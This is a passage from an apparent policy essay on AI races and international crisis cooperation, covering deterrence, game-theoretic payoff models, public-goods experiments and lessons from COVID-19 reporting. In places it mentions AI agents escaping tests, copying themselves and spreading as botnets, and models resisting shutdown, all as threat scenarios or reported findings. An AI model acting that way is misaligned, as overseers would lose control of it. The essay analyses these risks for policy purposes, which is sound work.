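However, the nuclear comparison makes MAIM look more stable than it would be. Under mutual assured destruction, a state threatens to retaliate after an obvious attack, whereas MAIM requires it to act first, based on intelligence about a rival's research. Companies already use AI to help build AI, and a government watching from outside could not tell exactly when AI had gone from helping human researchers to replacing them. It might strike a harmless project, or wait too long because progress looked steady from month to month.

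Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 is a closer precedent than the nuclear stand-off. The raid destroyed the reactor, but historians who have studied Iraqi sources think it pushed Saddam Hussein towards a larger and more secret weapons programme. A government that feared sabotage might likewise move its computers underground or spread its training over many sites. Supporters of MAIM could reasonably answer that such precautions are slow and expensive, and that the threat is meant to cause delay. But someone would still have to decide how to use that delay, as they would under MIRI's training limits.

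The bigger limitation for fast-onset crises is that threats only affect people who are making a choice. Fear of sabotage might stop a government from ordering a reckless project, but it can't stop a faulty update, a worm that criminals have released or a set of agents that have escaped from a test, because no government chose those events. Bombing a data centre also wouldn't retrieve a model that had already copied itself elsewhere. Deterrence could make some crises less likely by slowing the race, but it would contribute almost nothing to the response.

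### When an accident looks like an attack

Deterrence through mutual sabotage could also make the response to an AI crisis much more dangerous, because every government would expect its rivals to begin covertly, with spies and malicious code. If a Chinese company's AI agents damaged its own training cluster and its engineers couldn't explain the failure, officials in Beijing would have foreign sabotage as a ready explanation, and a plan to retaliate, before the investigation started.

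Something similar has happened with far less at stake. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, intruders broke into American military computers. Some of the traffic came through the Middle East, and officials suspected Iraq. Within weeks, investigators traced the intrusions to two teenagers in California and a young Israeli who had coached them. Nobody retaliated, partly because the investigators had time and the intruders had done little harm, neither of which would be true in a fast-onset AI crisis.

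Supporters of deterrence can point out that states have usually reacted calmly to cyberattacks. States have expelled diplomats, imposed sanctions and hacked back, but no cyberattack has yet started a war between major powers. Supporters can add that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want clear rules of escalation because they see the danger of misunderstanding.

The record of restraint is encouraging, but it comes from attacks that no government thought would decide its future. MAIM depends on leaders believing that advanced AI will decide theirs, because otherwise they would not risk bombing a rival's data centres. The belief that makes the threat credible would also make leaders less patient with an unexplained failure. A government that plans to rely on sabotage therefore needs a staffed channel, and its rival's promise to answer, more than other governments do.

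## Whether extreme stakes make cooperation rational

A government that stops building dangerous AI still faces the risk its rivals create. If a Chinese system escaped human control, Americans would suffer whether or not their own companies had stopped, and the reverse is also true. A state that limits itself alone gives up everything it hoped to gain from its own project and removes only part of the danger. Supporters of a treaty often answer that both powers should want to stop because the danger is so great. Whether they should depends on how each government rates the risk and what it expects the other to do.

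### What one company's delay achieved

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed in November 2026 that the company had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. He gave two main reasons in a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). The company wanted to better protect the model's weights and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay.

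The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its model of AI progress to estimate the delay's effect. The median estimate was that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

Six weeks shrank to three days at least partly because Anthropic kept doing research, so the three-day figure doesn't reflect only what rivals would do. Anthropic has also committed to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help build the next one, which may matter more. Lifland expects that doing this throughout the period when AI speeds up AI research would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found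 that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delays are modest because researchers would keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

The gaps between competitors are better evidence of what one party can achieve alone. Amodei wrote that American frontier companies' models are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If Anthropic had stopped all its work, another company would probably have reached the same abilities within months. If every American company had stopped, a Chinese one would probably have reached them within about a year.

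Amodei had already accepted this in September. He proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The only one a company can take alone is to let outside evaluators work inside it with roughly the access of an employee. The other two are coordination among companies in democracies, which he thinks will require government help, and coordination with states such as China.

One company's delay is also hard for outsiders to interpret. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and would have used its computers for later stages anyway. A Chinese company would have even less reason to trust that the delay was genuine, or to slow down in return.

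### An illustration with two governments

This example uses made-up numbers to show how the size of a catastrophe affects the choice between limiting AI development and racing. Two states each decide which to do. If both limit development, each gets 50. The winner of a race gets a prize of 100 and the loser gets 0. If both race, each has a 50% chance of winning. Racing also risks a catastrophe, in which the prize is destroyed and each state loses L, whoever caused it. The probability of catastrophe is 6% if one state races and 8% if both do.

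Suppose L is 100. A state that races alone has a 94% chance of winning the prize, which adds 94 to its expected payoff, and a 6% chance of losing 100, which subtracts 6, for a total of 88. The same calculation gives the other payoffs.

| A state's choice | Rival limits, L = 100 | Rival races, L = 100 | Rival limits, L = 900 | Rival races, L = 900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | 50 | −6 | 50 | −54 |
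| Race | 88 | 38 | 40 | −26 |

When L is 100, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get 38 each, though they would get 50 each if both limited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to limit does little by itself, because each state gains by breaking it even if the other keeps its promise.

When L is 900, racing alone yields only 40. A government confident that its rival will limit now does best by limiting too, so if both limit, neither has a reason to change. But if the rival races, racing is still better, yielding −26 compared with −54 for limiting, because a state that limits alone would bear most of the risk with no chance of the prize. Mutual limits and a mutual race are both stable, so economists call this a coordination game.

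Higher stakes have therefore made a cooperative outcome possible without guaranteeing it. By limiting instead of racing, a state gains 10 if its rival also limits and loses 28 if the rival races, so it should limit only if it is at least 74% sure that the rival will too. Even a treaty with weak penalties could help a great deal by giving each side good reason for that confidence. In the prisoner's dilemma, a treaty would have to change the payoffs.

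If L is large enough, a country doesn't need to trust its rival to limit. Above 2,300, limiting is the better choice even against a rival that races, because a second racer adds two percentage points of risk, which outweighs its 50% chance of winning the prize. Someone who expects superintelligence to kill everyone might put L far above 2,300 and want their own country to stop regardless of what China does.

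That conclusion depends entirely on the extra two points. A government that thinks its rival's project will bring the same risk anyway has no reason to stop, however large L is. It may even think that its own racing makes the world safer because its engineers are more careful. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post made roughly this case for Anthropic: if AI has about an 80% chance of going well when your company builds it quickly, and perhaps 60% when a competitor does, stopping alone makes a good outcome less likely. The reasoning is valid, but every competitor can apply it to itself, and they cannot all be more careful than each other.

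### One optimistic government is enough

So far both governments have agreed on the odds. Suppose one of them puts the risk of racing alone at 2% instead of 6%, while still agreeing that a catastrophe would mean a loss of 900. By its own estimate, racing alone has an expected value of 80, against 50 for keeping to mutual limits. It therefore defects, even though its leaders may be sincere when they say that losing control of AI would be a disaster for humanity.

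With these payoffs, a government would prefer restraint only if it put the risk of catastrophe above 5%. If it put the risk at 2%, it would prefer restraint only if the loss from the catastrophe exceeded 2,400, or 24 times the value of the prize. Emphasizing how terrible the outcome would be is therefore a poor way to persuade a government that thinks it is unlikely.

The cautious government cannot prevent the race by itself. Once it expects its rival to race, its best response is to race too, even though it believes both countries will end up worse off. A penalty worth more than 30 would bring the optimistic government back to mutual limits, provided someone could detect the violation. With that penalty, a treaty would work even between governments that never agree about the danger.

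A gap between 2% and 6% is small for this subject, as the 2023 survey of AI researchers showed. Governments hear from both optimists and pessimists, and can choose their advisers.

### How a race wears away safety

AI developers often trim their safety work a little because a competitor is close, and the competitor then does the same. They seldom choose between stopping and moving at full speed. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models these incremental cuts.

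In their model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ. It then chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster, whoever causes it, at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability, μ, determines how much skill matters compared with taking risks. When μ is large, a team gains little by taking more risks.

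In the simplest version, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. Suppose a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε. This raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of letting a rival win is worth s × e. But there is a 1/n chance that the team would have won anyway, in which case the cut only adds ε to the chance of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en). If that formula gives more than 1, teams choose complete safety. The result is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing its safety level alone.

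If two teams have full enmity and μ = 1, each chooses a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five such teams, it is 80%. With two teams and half the enmity, both choose complete safety and the risk disappears. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend merging projects and building trust between nations, and suggest that agreements could move teams away from a dangerous equilibrium.

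Knowledge of capabilities generally makes the race more dangerous. For two hostile teams with μ = 2, the formulas give no risk when nobody knows anyone's capability, 33% when each team knows only its own, and 42% when all capabilities are public. In the public case, the leader can take precautions only in proportion to its lead, so it can take few in a close race. However, when enmity is low and capability matters little, making all capabilities public can be safer than each team knowing only its own.

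This result is awkward for a treaty that relies on openness, but it doesn't count against inspections as such. Teams in the model learn how strong their rivals are, but not whether those rivals are keeping an agreement, since the model doesn't include one. Still, inspectors who revealed that two countries were about equally strong could make matters worse if the agreement later collapsed, which is a reason to have them report on compliance and as little else as possible.

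The model has no separate number for how bad a disaster would be, but enmity (e) reflects this because it measures how bad a rival's victory would be relative to a disaster. In the two-government illustration, a team's own win is worth 100, a rival's win 0 and a catastrophe −L, so e is 100/(100 + L). This gives an e of 0.5 when L is 100 and 0.1 when L is 900. For two teams that know nothing about capabilities, with μ at 0.5, the risk of disaster is 50% when L is 100 and zero when L is 900. On these assumptions, fear of disaster can be enough to make rivals careful without a treaty.

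However, the teams know exactly how much danger each cut in safety adds, while actual developers have to guess. The developer that underestimates the danger most will tend to cut safety the most, which helps it win. A race could therefore give the final decision to whichever developer is most wrong about the risk, even if the average competitor is sensible.

### Experiments with a known and an unknown danger line

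Economists have used small groups and real money to test whether people cooperate to avoid a shared disaster. They designed the experiments with climate change in mind, where damage becomes sudden and severe past a tipping point. AI resembles this problem in one important way, since researchers expect some level of capability to be dangerous but cannot say which.

*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) reports an experiment in which 500 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany played in groups of ten. Each player had €11 to spend on poker chips, which represented cuts in emissions. This was enough to buy ten chips at €0.10 each and then ten more at €1 each. Every chip anyone bought earned each member of the group €0.05. If the group bought too few chips in total, every player lost €15 from a separate fund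 of €20.

In one version, the players knew they needed exactly 150 chips. In four others, the computer drew the required number at random from a range centred on 150, after everyone had paid. Before buying, players proposed a group target and pledged an amount, but neither was binding.

In theory, cooperation fails once the range in which the required number of chips might lie is wider than about 15.8 chips, because the players then face a prisoner's dilemma instead of a coordination game. An expensive chip costs its buyer €0.95 after the €0.05 return. If the range is 10 chips wide, each extra chip within it cuts the risk of losing €15 by 10 percentage points, which is worth €1.50, so a player who expects the others to do their share should buy it. If the range is 20 chips wide, the same chip is worth only €0.75, so a selfish player keeps the money.

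| Chips needed | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The six remaining groups in the 145-to-155 version still had at least a 30% chance of escaping. When the range was only slightly wider, every group failed. Players in the wider versions bought some chips, but mostly the cheap ones. Honesty declined along with cooperation, even though the students came from the same pool. They mostly kept their pledges when they had an incentive to do so.

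Barrett and Dannenberg also cite earlier work showing that uncertainty about how bad the disaster would be has no such effect. If that holds for AI, research on where loss of control begins would promote cooperation more than further argument about whether it would kill millions or everyone.

One weakness of this experiment is that each group played for real only once, so nobody could respond to what the others had actually paid. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) reports a ten-round game played by 240 people in groups of six at the University of Western Australia. Each player began with $40 and could pay $0, $2 or $4 per round. If the group's total fell short of the threshold, everyone lost 90% of what they had left.

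When players knew that the threshold was $120, 90% of groups reached it. When it could be anywhere from $0 to $240, only 30% paid that much. Other groups began with the same wide range, but an unexpected warning halfway through narrowed it. A warning that put the threshold between $84 and $156 raised the share of groups paying $120 to only 40%. A more precise warning, between $108 and $132, raised it to 70%, though with ten groups per version that improvement could be chance. Only two of the ten groups that got the more precise warning paid the $132 that would have made them completely safe.

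Late evidence can therefore revive cooperation if it is precise, but the follow-up suggests that precision may not be enough when cooperation is expensive. In *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, Hurlstone, White and Newell recruited 750 adults online for a similar game. When a known threshold required half of the group's money, every group reached it. When the threshold was three quarters, only 64% of groups reached it if it was known, and 28% if it was uncertain. Groups that learned halfway through that the threshold was higher than they had thought paid more, but only 28% to 36% of them reached it.

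AI is a harder case than these on both counts. Proposed compute limits range over a factor of ten thousand. If those limits indicate where experts think danger begins, the uncertainty is far greater than in any of the experiments. A halt to frontier training would also be expensive. Fear of crossing a threshold that no one has located will probably not be enough by itself to hold the United States and China back.

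### How far student groups resemble governments

The most obvious objection is that students playing for a few euros are very different from heads of government deciding about national survival. The students' youth, at least, doesn't seem to explain the results. When the threshold was high, uncertainty also harmed cooperation among the 750 adults in the online game, whose average age was 40.

The differences in what the players could do matter more. Players in the German experiment were anonymous, had identical interests and could not punish anyone. The United States and China have dealt with each other for decades, can offer trade or threaten to restrict it, and use intelligence agencies to watch each other. Two countries can also coordinate more easily than ten strangers. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* points out that a threshold gives a large emitter such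 as China or the United States a selfish reason to act, because its own cuts may decide whether the world avoids catastrophe. Each of the two leading AI powers has that kind of influence over whether an AI catastrophe occurs.

Other differences make cooperation between governments harder. In the game, if one player contributed too little, the others could make up the shortfall, but American restraint could not offset a Chinese project that lost control of its AI, or the reverse. Players all learned from the same instructions that a threshold existed and how likely each possible value was. Governments disagree about whether there is a threshold, and companies with billions of dollars at stake try to influence what they conclude. A president may also gain from a race if it boosts economic growth before an election, while the country bears most of the risk later.

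Hurlstone and colleagues urge caution about applying their numbers to actual climate targets. The same caution applies to AI, and the results don't show that two governments facing a known danger would cooperate eight times out of ten. The more useful finding is that cooperation failed when players no longer had an incentive to cooperate, roughly where the theory had predicted. Governments respond to incentives too, so they would probably also cooperate less as their incentives to do so weaken.

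### The case for racing

Some people accept that racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) is dangerous and still favour it. In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reconstruct this view before arguing against it. They define AGI as AI at least as good as the most competent people at every kind of mental work.

The case for racing to build AGI has four premises: AGI is feasible soon; whoever controls it while competitors don't will gain a "decisive strategic advantage", enough to dominate every other country; a nation's security therefore depends on who gets it; and some other country is already racing or soon will be. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 essays reportedly influenced officials in Washington, wrote that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". That year, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme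 modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop AGI.

Supporters add that a slower pace also has drawbacks. People would wait longer for cures and economic growth. Safety researchers need advanced models to study and to use as assistants, so slowing AI might slow safety research too. And if AI soon takes over AI research, a small lead could quickly become a very large one, which makes it riskier to let a rival get ahead.

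Amodei supports a slower pace, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

The fear of domination is serious, and the illustration understates it by valuing a lost race at 0. If a rival's victory is worth −200 to the loser, with L still at 900, mutual limits remain stable, because a government that races alone still gets only 40, compared with 50 if it limits too. But a government that limits while its rival races now gets −242, compared with −118 if it races too. It would therefore have to be about 93% sure of its rival's restraint before limiting, instead of 74%. Two governments that both prefer mutual limits could still race because each is only 90% sure that the other will limit.

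### The reply to it

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer in terms of self-interest and at first grant the four premises. They list five ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe: a takeover by AI with the wrong goals, misuse by whoever controls it, a war to stop a rival from getting it, a series of disruptions that ends in collapse, and a gradual transfer of power from people to machines. Technical work on alignment directly addresses only the first. The other four require laws, diplomacy and institutional adaptation, and a race leaves less time for all three.

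Racing also undermines the safety research that is supposed to make it tolerable. Many researchers work on tests that show when a model has become dangerous, but a warning is of little use to a country that would lose too much by stopping. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models, or to use it for safety work, before the next one replaces it. Safety research does need advanced models, but this is a weak argument for racing because researchers also need time with them.

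They then question how much the winner would gain. A country with slightly better AI than its rival may not be able to dominate it, and a large lead is hard to keep. Spies could steal the model's weights, since AI companies' security is generally thought to be far too weak to keep out a determined state. A frightened rival might sabotage the project or bomb its data centres. And if AI improved itself very fast, humans might lose control of it, in which case no country would have the advantage.

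Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum summarise the argument in a series of payoff tables. The first is a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual restraint gives each side 3, racing alone gives 4, a mutual race gives each side 2 and restraint against a racer gives 0. The dangers of a race lower the payoff for a mutual race from 2 to 1, and doubts about the prize lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, the one that has the highest payoff whatever the rival does.

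That conclusion is correct but weaker than it sounds. With those two changes, a state gets 3 against a restrained rival whether it races or not, and against a racing rival it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is therefore never worse and sometimes better, so a cautious minister might still choose it. The argument would be stronger if it counted the catastrophes a lone racer might cause against that racer's payoff, because any such reduction would bring the payoff for racing alone below 3 and produce a coordination game, as in the illustration with L at 900.

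They take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race, because they don't think any rival is certain to. They argue that a country that races makes its rival more likely to race too, and that deterrence, cooperation and enforceable agreements can all make this less likely. In July 2025 they could also argue that no AGI race had begun, because governments were investing relatively little in frontier AI and researchers still moved between countries. They cited work by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh that found no good evidence of a Chinese race to AGI.

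Some of this is now out of date. Trump now describes AI as a contest that someone will win, and Amodei writes of "a race" between American companies. But a race between companies is different from two governments doing everything they can to reach AGI first, and China's release of many leading models for anyone to download is hard to reconcile with a secret push for domination. The case for racing depends most on the still unproven premise that China will race whatever the United States does.

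Lifland proposes testing this by having the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. The United States would resume only if talks failed and China's leaders seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as it could without losing. This plan suits a coordination game because it starts with restraint and abandons it only on evidence that China will race. The pause would use up some of the American lead, which may be as short as six months, so the talks would need a deadline. The plan would appeal only to a government that already thought racing alone was a bad bet.

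### Evidence that could bring risk estimates together

Cooperation can be rational for two governments even if their estimates of the danger differ. In the illustration with L at 900, it is enough that both put the risk of racing alone above 5% and that each knows the other does. Evidence helps only if it convinces the more sceptical government, which it won't if that government can dismiss it as a rival's propaganda.

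Incidents have changed some people's minds. Amodei thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He writes that AI's growing role in building its successors and the Hugging Face break-in persuaded him to call for a slower pace in 2026. The Trump administration knew about the break-in and still opposed global limits. A sceptic could even find the break-in reassuring, since it did little damage.

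Predictions with dates would be harder to explain away. Amodei worried in September that within six to twelve months a similar group of agents could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Officials from both countries could agree now on how to test that claim in a sealed network and which results would count for or against it. The cautious government should lower its estimate of the risk if the agents fail, and the sceptical one should raise its estimate if they succeed. The sceptical government has no reason to take part if only a success would change anyone's estimate.

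Who runs the tests also matters. If an American laboratory reported that advanced models resist being switched off, Beijing might suspect an attempt to slow China down. It would find the same result harder to ignore if Chinese researchers got it from a Chinese model. Each country could run an agreed set of tests on its own systems and exchange the findings without sharing model weights. The September dialogue could include this work, since Bessent expects the two sides to compare testing methods anyway.

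The experiments suggest that general warnings will not be enough to make governments cooperate. Warnings worked best when they placed the threshold within about 10% of its true value, and nobody can currently be that precise about AI. Governments could instead agree on a line they can recognise, such as building AI systems that design and train their successors without human involvement, and penalise crossing it. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend something similar for climate change when the natural threshold is too uncertain to deter anyone, and cite the trade restrictions that helped the Montreal Protocol succeed.

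Governments should also update their pledges as evidence comes in. In the online game, players' initial pledges were a poor guide to what they would eventually pay, but the pledges they made halfway through were much better. An agreement could require each government to restate its limits and its estimate of the danger after every round of joint tests. Governments would have to start this process well before they felt any urgency, because in a fast-onset crisis the damage may be the first evidence that convinces everyone.

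## How states may exploit a crisis

Once an AI crisis begins, a government may be able to gain an advantage by acting against the common interest. It might hide an accident in one of its own laboratories, or keep training AI models while a rival stops to investigate. An official may do this simply to spare the country a trade ban or a company a lawsuit.

COVID-19 is the best evidence of how governments behave in a crisis covered by a binding agreement, because nearly all of them were already legally bound to report outbreaks when it began. The pandemic spread more slowly than a computer worm would, but fast enough that governments had to rely on existing rules.

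### Hiding an incident

A government that hides an incident avoids embarrassment, sanctions and demands for inspections, while other countries lose time they could have used to protect themselves. As an illustration with made-up numbers, suppose AI agents escape from a laboratory. If the government discloses the escape, other states help contain it, but the government loses 20 units in trade and reputation. If it stays silent, there is a 70% chance that its own engineers fix the problem. Otherwise the agents spread, and the state loses 50 units while other states lose 200.

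| The government's choice | Its own expected loss | Others' expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Hide | 15 | 60 | 75 |

The government hides because it expects to lose less that way, although hiding makes the expected total loss almost four times as large. Suppose other states offer technical help and promise not to punish a government that reports promptly, which reduces the government's loss from disclosure to 10. The government then discloses. Even if the other states lost 10 by helping, they would still be better off, because they lose 60 on average when the government hides.

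A penalty could also change the choice. If a state lost another 17 or more when its concealment failed, its average loss from hiding would exceed 20. But a government that had already been silent for two days would face the penalty if it confessed, which gives it a reason to stay silent. An agreement should therefore protect late reports too, though less generously, as long as they arrive before anyone else finds out.

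Overconfidence is harder to fix. If the laboratory's managers persuade the government that they have a 90% chance of solving the problem alone, the government expects to lose only 5 by hiding it, and will still hide it if disclosure means losing 10. OpenAI's managers failed to see the significance of a security incident on 5 July 2026, so a government that relied on a laboratory's managers for advice could easily be too optimistic.

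Governments have hidden outbreaks for similar reasons. The first International Health Regulations, created in 1969, required states to tell the World Health Organization (WHO) about cases of a few diseases, such as cholera and plague. David Heymann of Chatham House recalled at the *ESWI pandemic preparedness summit* (2022) that some states did not report cases, to avoid sanctions that would harm their economies. South Africa reported the Omicron variant of COVID-19 in November 2021, and within days Britain, the EU and the United States had restricted travel from southern Africa. South Africa's government complained that they were punishing it for good science. The restrictions may have been reasonable given what people knew, but they also showed other governments that reporting early can still harm a country's economy.

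The most useful duty here probably falls on the states that receive a report. They could promise to help and, for a limited period, not to impose sanctions because of what the report reveals. This protection from blame could leave victims without compensation, so a common fund could pay them. The protection could also exclude states that had knowingly allowed reckless tests.

### Reporting late

A government may gain from delaying disclosure even if it expects the truth to come out. It can repair its own systems first, prepare its explanation and avoid a panic if the problem turns out to be small. Other countries then start their responses late, and in a fast-onset crisis they could miss most of the time in which a response would help.

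States revised the health regulations in 2005 partly to prevent such delays. National officials have 48 hours to assess an urgent event and then 24 hours to notify WHO if it might become an international emergency. They also have 24 hours to answer when WHO asks them to verify a report, according to *Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations*.

WHO learned of the outbreak in Wuhan on 31 December 2019, but not through a notification from China. In *COVID-19*, its main report to WHO's member states, the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response (2021) identified three routes by which the news reached WHO. Taiwan's disease control agency wrote to WHO after seeing media reports, WHO's monitoring system picked up a translated Chinese news story, and WHO's office in China noticed a public bulletin from Wuhan's health commission.

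A commentary in Policy Options argues that it is legitimate to question whether China met the 24-hour deadline for notifying WHO. A breach would be hard to prove, because the time for assessment starts when a report reaches the national level. If national officials first heard on 31 December, the three days allowed for assessment and notification ended on 3 January, when they briefed WHO on 44 cases. China may therefore have technically met the deadline.

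The delays that followed probably mattered more. The Independent Panel's chronology shows that the Wuhan Institute of Virology had sequenced almost the entire genome by 2 January, but the first public sequence appeared on 11 January. Chinese experts publicly confirmed on 20 January that the virus was spreading between people. By then, travellers had carried it to Thailand and Japan. In a companion report, *How an outbreak became a pandemic* (2021), the Panel found that information about cases had come too slowly and some duties to share it were too vague.

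*Lessons Learnt From the COVID-19 Pandemic* is much more favorable to China. When the related disease SARS appeared in November 2002, WHO received its first report the following February. In 2020, by this account, Chinese officials informed WHO within a week of identifying the first cases. Reporting did get faster, but according to the Panel's chronology, much of the improvement came from doctors, journalists and software that scans the news. The 2005 regulations let WHO act on such unofficial sources, which makes concealment less likely to work. An AI agreement should likewise allow action on reports from companies, researchers and victims.

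Some late reports have causes other than opportunism. *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region* (Talwar, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 56 people trained in field epidemiology who worked in 19 countries and territories. Half said that a lack of staff had a high impact on reporting, the largest share for any barrier. About 71% said that training in what to report and how had a high impact in enabling it. Economic and reputational worries also discouraged reports. The sample is small and self-selected, but the results suggest that deadlines alone won't help much if nobody on duty recognises an incident.

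Local officials may also have reasons to hide things from their own government. On 3 January 2020, the day national officials briefed WHO, Wuhan police reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about the illness. A treaty that only requires governments to pass on what they know would not protect someone like Li, so an agreement on AI crises should also require states to protect people who report incidents.

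A prompt warning also doesn't guarantee a response. WHO declared an international emergency, its highest alert at the time, on 30 January 2020, when it knew of 98 cases in 18 countries outside China. Most governments then did little in February, which the Independent Panel calls "a lost month". The Panel thinks waiting seemed less damaging to them than acting before they were certain. States that receive an AI warning could make the same mistake, so an agreement should give them duties too, such as checking their own networks within hours.

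### Speeding up while others pause

A state that keeps developing AI while its rival pauses can catch up or extend its lead. By Amodei's account, American models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, so a one-month American pause that China ignored would use up at least a twelfth of the lead. The danger that prompted the pause might also remain if the rival's models had the same fault. The government that paused would also be less willing to pause again.

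Nuclear testing offers a close parallel, unlike the pandemic, in which no country could gain much by letting the virus spread. In late 1958, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing, though no treaty required them to. The Soviet Union secretly prepared to resume and began a series of dozens of tests on 1 September 1961. The United States responded with underground tests two weeks later but did not resume atmospheric testing until April 1962. France, which had never joined the pause, had tested its first bomb in 1960.

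A duty to pause would be more attractive if it applied to both sides at once and lasted only a few weeks unless they renewed it. It should cover only the type of system involved in the incident, so that neither side has to stop all its work because of one fault. Allowing each side to resume if the other broke the pause would remove much of the gain from cheating, but only if violations were discovered within weeks.

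### Stealing or attacking while a rival is weak

An AI accident would keep a company's security staff busy and might force it to give outside helpers emergency access, making it easier for a foreign intelligence agency to steal the model's weights. The theft would give a second country a valuable model, but one that the first country had just failed to control. A more aggressive government could disrupt the company's repairs or attack other targets while officials were distracted. Investigators who found a foreign intruder during an accident might also wrongly conclude that the intruder had caused it.

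Espionage continued during the COVID-19 pandemic. In July 2020, Britain, the United States and Canada accused hackers working for Russian intelligence of trying to steal vaccine research, which Russia denied. The theft of a frontier AI model could endanger everyone, whereas the theft of vaccine research mostly harmed its owners.

States could promise not to enter or disrupt the systems of a laboratory, or of the people helping it, during a declared incident. UN experts set a modest precedent in 2015 when they agreed on a voluntary norm that states should not harm one another's computer emergency response teams. A binding rule would be easy to draft but hard to enforce, because a skilled spy might go unnoticed for months. It may be most useful to a government that wants to restrain its own agencies, since that government could point to the protection its laboratories would get in return.

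### Hoarding chips and fixes

Governments hoarded masks and vaccines during the COVID-19 pandemic. In an AI crisis, they might hoard chips, software fixes, or the AI models best at finding and repairing security weaknesses. A government that keeps these at home protects its own citizens sooner, and its companies may win business from less protected competitors. Other countries remain exposed for longer, and a computer worm can keep attacking from their machines.

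Export restrictions spread within weeks during the COVID-19 pandemic in 2020. The World Trade Organization's *Export Prohibitions and Restrictions* (2020) counted 80 countries and separate customs territories that had introduced them by 23 April. Most covered medical supplies, though some extended to food and toilet paper. WTO staff warned of a domino effect, in which one country's restrictions lead others to impose their own. Hoarding is then partly defensive, because a government that expects its suppliers to restrict exports has a reason to restrict its own first.

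Trade law did little to prevent this. It generally bans export restrictions but allows temporary ones to relieve critical shortages of essential products, and in a global emergency almost every country has such a shortage. States must notify the WTO of new restrictions as soon as possible, and within six months at the latest. By late April, 39 of the 72 members with restrictions had notified them, or 13 of 46 if the EU counts as one member. The others were not necessarily breaking the rule, because most of the six months remained. An AI agreement that copied the exception and the deadline would be nearly useless in a fast-onset crisis.

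Rich countries then bought most of the early vaccines. When the Independent Panel reported in May 2021, Australia, Canada, the United States and several others had secured enough doses to cover their populations twice. COVAX, the international scheme for sharing vaccines, aimed to buy 2 billion doses by the end of 2021. By mid-March it had shipped 30 million, or 1.5% of that. WHO had also set up a pool for sharing patents, data and know-how. Forty-one countries supported it in principle, but after a year it had received no contributions.

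Some of this buying was useful. In 2020 nobody knew which vaccines would work, so governments ordered several, and their money helped to develop and produce them. One American agency had put $14 billion into COVID-19 products by November 2020. The excess orders became harder to defend once several vaccines proved effective and poorer countries still had very few doses.

Software fixes should be easier to share than vaccines, because copying them costs almost nothing. Governments still have a reason to withhold them, because unrepaired flaws are useful for spying. WannaCry spread through a Windows flaw that the US National Security Agency had reportedly exploited for years. The agency told Microsoft only after someone had stolen its hacking tool. States could agree to release, within hours, any fix for a flaw that an AI system was already exploiting. Intelligence agencies would object less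 to this than to a duty to disclose every flaw they know of.

Chips are scarce, as vaccines were, so sharing them requires sacrifice. Governments could agree in advance to reserve a small share of computing power for countries under attack. Once an attack had begun, they would find it much harder to agree on who should get help.

### Leaving the costs to others

Containing a crisis protects every country, including those that contribute nothing. Each government can therefore save money by letting others pay for the investigators, the emergency computing power and the repairs. If enough governments do this, the response is late or too small. A worm like the one Guan and colleagues built would then draw computing power from infected machines in countries that can't afford to clean them up.

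The same problem slowed the response to COVID-19. The Independent Panel concluded that COVAX would have secured more of the early vaccine supply if it had had enough money from the start. Between 2011 and 2021, eleven high-level panels and commissions produced 16 reports on pandemic preparation, but states carried out few of their suggestions, according to *How an outbreak became a pandemic*.

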